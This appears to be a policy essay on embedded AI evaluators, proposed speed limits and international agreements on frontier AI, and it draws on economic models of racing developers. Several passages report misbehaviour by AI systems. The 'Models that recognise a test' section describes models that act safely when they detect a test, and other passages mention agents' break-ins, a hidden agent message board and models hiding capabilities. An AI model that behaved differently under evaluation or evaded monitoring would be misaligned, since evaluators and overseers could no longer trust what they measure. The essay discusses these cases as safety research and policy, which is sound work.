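An evaluator who works inside the company can follow a model from the start of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which outsiders cannot see by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes to do this work, but the 2026 incidents support the conclusion.

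Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company admit a team with "employee-like" access to check safety practices, report incidents and assess the training process. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to do so.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

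Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. An evaluator such as METR would still not know whatever Anthropic doesn't know. But a team with no model to release might have read the records of the April break-ins sooner.

OpenAI has given four organisations access on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

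METR's assignment at OpenAI is the one most likely to uncover gaps that nobody there has noticed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover other runs. Mowshowitz welcomes all four projects but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised.

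The main complaint is about assessors' limited access to staff conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

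An assessor who could speak only to approved staff might never have met the people at OpenAI who knew about the agents' message board in July. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no industry standard for such work exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Evaluators also have to be independent. Accenture, Anthropic's first named evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they do other significant business with. Unlike The American Conservative, Tom's Guide describes the $1 billion as the amount each of the two companies expects to invest in AI safety over five years. If so, Accenture may earn much less than $200 million a year from evaluating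 Anthropic.

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and their record is mixed. About 65 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about those trades out of its reports to the examiners. METR, by comparison, has six people at Anthropic. Deep access also makes evaluators a target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to public models from it and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

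### Models that recognise a test

Apollo and OpenAI have jointly demonstrated that some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A model might attack an outside system in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but detect nine out of ten tests and behave perfectly in those. Testers would then see about one attack in 10,000 runs and underestimate the danger tenfold. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

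Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control without deeper access. Evaluators inside a company can partly avoid this problem by reading records of training and everyday use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Such a suspicion can also make a model more dangerous, as happened when Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

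### Knowing and going ahead anyway

Information helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse could develop cracks around the nozzles in the lid, and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. It let the plant run until February at the owner's request. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the delay. This happened after more than twenty years of better training, at the same plant where an earlier stuck valve should have been a warning to Three Mile Island.

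California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar charge against OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state has sued the company, citing 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is true, further training for OpenAI's operators would achieve little.

Penalties could give companies a reason to use what they know, but Illinois's are small. A repeated violation costs at most $3 million, which Anthropic took in about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. That would at least stop companies from dropping these measures when they become inconvenient. For now, what evaluators may see and publish depends on their agreements with the companies, and each company decides when to start its next training run.

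## Can a limit that binds every developer do better than restricting rivals?

A developer that slows down alone risks being overtaken by one that doesn't. Restricting its competitors reduces that risk, and so does a common limit, which slows every developer at once. A common limit could therefore give developers time to learn without requiring any of them to be ahead. But each developer would prefer that only the others slow down, and somebody has to check that they all obey.

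### When companies would slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that each choose a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable company is above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove this risk at once, because existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches up.

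Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster happens. If both keep to the safety threshold, profits grow only at g(α − β), but there is no hazard. Let r be the rate at which companies discount future profits and λ a constant hazard above the threshold. Relative to current profits, racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each company and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing pays at least as well as racing if

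λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the hazard has to be at least 5 per cent a year. Racing stops being stable above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, this cutoff is 10 per cent.

| Yearly hazard | What the two companies do | What a common limit would change |
|---|---|---|
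| Below 5% | Race, because both earn more that way | It would have to force them to slow down |
| 5% to 10% | Either both race or both pace | It could assure each that the other will pace |
| Above 10% | Can keep pacing, while a permanent race is unstable | Less, unless safety is already far behind |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of the paper's examples, two evenly matched companies would each earn about 16 per cent more if both paced than if both raced. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing. A common limit is most useful here, because both companies want to pace and only lack confidence that the other will.

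Below 5 per cent, the companies lose money by slowing down. The public may still want them to slow down, since the companies in the model count only their own lost profits and a disaster would hurt many other people. An agreement that could have held early on may fail later. If the companies have already gone far beyond what is safe, the leader in the model keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

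Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 2 per cent, because companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can observe each other's models only after a lag of L years. A company that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and the values used above, their formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is at most about five months when the hazard is 5.2 per cent, a year when it is 5.5 per cent, and just over two years when it is 6 per cent. American companies often keep models in-house for months, so in this example secrecy prevents an agreement only when the danger is barely large enough to justify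 one. An embedded evaluator who reports on internal models would shorten the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the hazard. Companies that took weeks or months to notice their own agents' break-ins probably don't. Suppose the true hazard is 7 per cent, but both companies believe it is 3 per cent. By the same formula, each expects to earn more by racing, so they race, even though they would have earned more by pacing. If only one company makes this mistake, it will still race, and the other cannot maintain joint pacing alone. Deployers' ignorance therefore undermines voluntary restraint as well as causing accidents. Promises from a rival would not help, because these companies would race even if they trusted each other completely.

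A law could slow developers down whatever they believed, but the people who write it also need some idea of the hazard to know whether it will help. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2019) models teams that choose between safe and unsafe development and tend to copy whoever does well. When powerful AI is close, careless teams usually win, and regulation helps if the risk is moderate, because carelessness then benefits the teams but harms society. If the risk is high, teams choose safety without regulation. If it is low, a safety rule does more harm by slowing progress than it prevents. When powerful AI is far off, society may benefit from more risk-taking than the teams would choose.

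### Slowing everyone compared with removing a rival

Gan estimates how much a common limit could achieve. His model follows three developers through a critical period, from when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. A larger share ends the period sooner and improves the developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but adds to a hazard that all three face. Safety research continues throughout, so slower developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability.

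| Situation | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one developer slows to the pace of the best common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

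Removing one of three rivals does slightly better, providing about 32 per cent of the common rule's benefit. But a common rule that delayed every developer by no more than a year would reduce the risk more than removing a rival would, and no developer would have to leave.

The large difference comes from how each side values a month of delay. Under a common rule, a delay leaves everyone's chance of winning the prize unchanged, so the industry loses only what it gives up by waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. A developer in a race with N competitors, itself included, accepts another month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

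Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers the total is 8.3 per cent, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. The other 0.75 points are three times 0.25 because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates.

For a single developer, the formula gives 0.25 per cent, the same as under the best common rule. Excluding every rival could therefore slow the remaining developer as much as that rule would. This supports the argument for restriction if it removes every rival, but chip controls leave several American competitors in place.

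Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that result. The model is therefore not evidence that real developers race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead, the best common rule still lowers it, to about 4 per cent, but the benefit is much smaller. Gan also leaves out what customers and patients would lose if better AI arrived 51 months later.

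In the model, developers race faster when they feel safer, which complicates the case for improving their knowledge. When Gan makes safety research more productive, developers lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain by speeding up. If every developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk in a race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety work under a common rule, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Knowledge still helps a great deal in a race, but it helps more when developers cannot use it to go faster.

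Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for all developers to publish their findings on capability immediately and in full. No developer could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added to the shared frontier. In the model, they would voluntarily slow to the pace that the best common rule would set.

In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, which would restore some of the competition. Full publication would also give Chinese developers everything that American controls are meant to keep from them, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this calculation. To get the benefits of openness, a government would have to give up much of its policy of restricting rivals or include foreign developers in the same arrangement.

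### The speed limits that companies propose

In November 2026, Amodei proposed two kinds of speed limit in an outline for a federal law. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successors. A government agency could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

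A fixed wait slows developers more as AI does more of their work. Suppose a developer needs three months to build a successor with the help of its newest model. A 90-day wait doubles this to six months if the developer makes no progress in the meantime. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the same wait quadruples the cycle to four months. However fast research becomes, a developer could go through at most about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

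But a developer could take a larger step in each generation and keep working with its older models during the wait. It could also improve a model in many small stages, none significant enough to trigger a wait. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

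The other limit would link capability to safety. A law could cap the computing power that developers use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy a model beyond a certain capability level until they meet the safety standard for that level. Amodei prefers the second option, with a regulator setting the levels, according to UA.News.

Unlike a fixed number of days, such a standard adapts to what people know. If safety research goes well, developers can move on quickly, and if it stalls, they have to wait. But somebody has to measure both the danger and the safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval.

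Regulators who set a safety standard may be as ignorant as the people who deploy AI, and so choose the wrong tests. A waiting period requires less knowledge, because an inspector needs to establish only that a model is a significant advance and when the developer began using it for research. The two limits work better together, because the waiting period gives some protection when the tests are wrong, and the standard can stop a developer whose model is still unsafe after the 90 days.

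Mowshowitz also worries that companies could follow the wording of the rules but not their purpose. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That reason wouldn't apply if those states paused too.

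Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a response proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI's reasoning, as reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, ties the limit to what the people in charge know, since even a perfectly well-behaved system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

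OpenAI would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity may also miss much of the danger. Hacking caused the worst incidents of 2026, and reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

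UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI does describe the problem a common limit is supposed to solve. It says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also wants many companies to succeed, not just one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. On this view, a common limit would preserve competition while making it less dangerous.

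### What companies have signed and what Congress may pass

The only agreement that the main American companies have signed sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though it says that turning these steps into law may make sense.

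Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. Its audits could still reduce the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety work. The accord might also make a speed limit easier to introduce, since auditors already working with a company could also check its pace. But companies that wanted to avoid a speed limit could cite the accord as evidence that they were already doing enough.

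AI companies' behaviour gives some reason for suspicion. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, likes much of Amodei's essay but notes that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, its own draft of October, which contained none of these limits. The draft would also have made the Commerce Department the only agency that could ask a court to suspend a model (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Amodei now says promoting his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic's commitment by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

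The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Trump is a large obstacle to a limit that binds every developer. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States must keep its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*).

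### Why the companies can't simply agree

Competition law limits what AI companies can agree to among themselves. If rivals agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from, whatever the motive. Amodei said in September that companies could not coordinate their pace without an exemption from American antitrust law. Altman replied that they did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public confidence. But OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would be illegal, according to a Wired report cited in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

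The two men were partly talking about different things. A company can admit auditors, or write a safety case before a training run, without consulting anybody. It can also delay its own next model, as Anthropic has done. The legal risk begins when it makes its delay conditional on a competitor's. That condition would give each company the assurance it lacks, that the other will delay too.

Antitrust law leaves developers some room to cooperate. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies a *rule of reason* to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreed test for dangerous capabilities looks like a standard, while an agreed release calendar looks more like a restriction on output. The boundary is uncertain enough that the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular safety meetings planned under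 the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

Congress could grant a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on safety standards and the pace of research, and keep the ban on agreements about prices. Gan thinks his model supports this distinction but does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. The companies would still choose the terms, so Doctorow's suspicion that incumbents want protection from competition would still apply. A legal limit on the pace of research would avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of negotiating an agreement. It would also bind a developer that refused to join such an agreement.

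### Does restricting China help it agree?

An American law would bind only developers within its reach, so Amodei also wants coordination with China. He believes America can have "the best of both worlds" by regulating its own developers and denying China chips, rented computing power and the chance to copy American models, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

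*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety. It helps if they trust each other, if they all gain when everyone cooperates and all suffer when nobody does, and if a party loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. Restricting a rival changes several of these conditions, some in ways that help cooperation and others in ways that hinder it.

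The best argument for combining restriction with a common limit is that a lead protects the leader against cheating. Suppose both countries agree to halve their pace, but China secretly continues at full speed. A seven-month lead would give the United States 14 months to discover the cheating before China caught up, while a two-month lead would give it only four. A government with more time to detect cheating can accept an agreement that is harder to verify, so restrictions may make the United States more willing to sign.

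Restrictions could also give China a reason to sign, since a country that expects to lose a race should prefer an agreed limit. The United States could offer to relax its controls in return for inspections, which would give China something to lose if it broke the agreement. But a restriction is useful in bargaining only if the government imposing it is willing to lift it. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the two countries negotiate, which leaves China with little to gain on chips by agreeing.

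China also has to believe that the limit is not just another restriction. The experts quoted in the Global Times already suspect American motives, and new chip controls give them more reason to do so. The controls may also increase enmity between the two countries, which would make the race more dangerous.

China should find a ceiling on AI capability much easier to accept than an equal limit on the speed of development. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries halve their speed, the difference in capability stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts, and China gives up any chance of catching up. If they instead agree not to pass a certain level until they have adequate safeguards, China can continue until it reaches that level and draws even. Americans who want to preserve their lead should therefore prefer the speed limit.

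Fudenberg and Koh describe something like the ceiling, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the company that is behind races to catch up. The two keep to the safety threshold together only once they are level. A larger gap makes the leader less willing to wait, since it has more to give up. If the model is a fair guide, a restriction that widens the lead could make the leader less willing to accept joint pacing, and would delay the two sides drawing level.

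This conflicts with the argument about protection against cheating, but the two may apply at different times. A lead helps a nervous government begin negotiating. An agreement meant to last then has to offer the other side something better than staying behind. Limited restrictions that a government is willing to trade for verified restraint seem more likely to lead to a common limit than restrictions designed to maximize the lead. There is no case in AI that could confirm this.

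After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone develops AI. But one country could learn through the incident channel about a fault that its own developers share, and the two countries don't have to settle their argument over chips first.

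### What inspectors would need to show

Anthropic has said that a slowdown would require the leading developers to take part and a credible way to verify that they had slowed. Scientific American reports that the company pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could count the missiles and watch the other side destroy them. But AI developers use the same chips to serve customers, study safety and build stronger models, so counting chips doesn't show how quickly a developer is advancing.

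Inspectors would have to find out how each developer divides its computing power among these uses, which may require access to records of individual jobs. Reinforcement learning makes the division harder to see from outside, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would also need to know when a developer finished a model and whether its staff or agents had used that model for research before the period ended.

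Gan's best common rule might require very precise inspection, because it allows each developer to spend only 0.06 per cent of its computing power on capability research. By his formulas, a developer that secretly spent 1 per cent would finish the critical period after about 46 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize against two honest rivals would rise from 33 to about 74 per cent. An inspector would therefore have to detect a diversion of less than 1 per cent of a developer's computing power. The weaker rule, which delays everyone by at most 12 months, allows about 8 per cent and should be easier to check, because a developer would have to hide much more research to gain as much. Negotiators may have to accept a less ambitious limit because they can verify it.

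A capability ceiling would require the same tests of unreleased models for every developer, and the testers would need a way to tell whether a model was hiding what it could do. METR's access to Anthropic is a start, but it covers one willing company, and Anthropic can still redact some findings. Chinese and American companies would probably not give each other's evaluators the same access, since the evaluators could take trade secrets or help steal a model. The two countries might instead let their own inspectors work under shared rules and allow the other side to check selected evidence.

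Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared developers. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but a government could use part of an ordinary one for secret research. Efficiency improvements reduce the computing power such projects need, so a threshold that catches every dangerous project one year may miss some the next.

Finally, cheating must have consequences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one company cheats, the other starts racing again and never stops, which deters cheating as long as both prefer pacing. They also mention proposals in which the United States and China would threaten to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. That threat might deter a government that doesn't fear a race, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.
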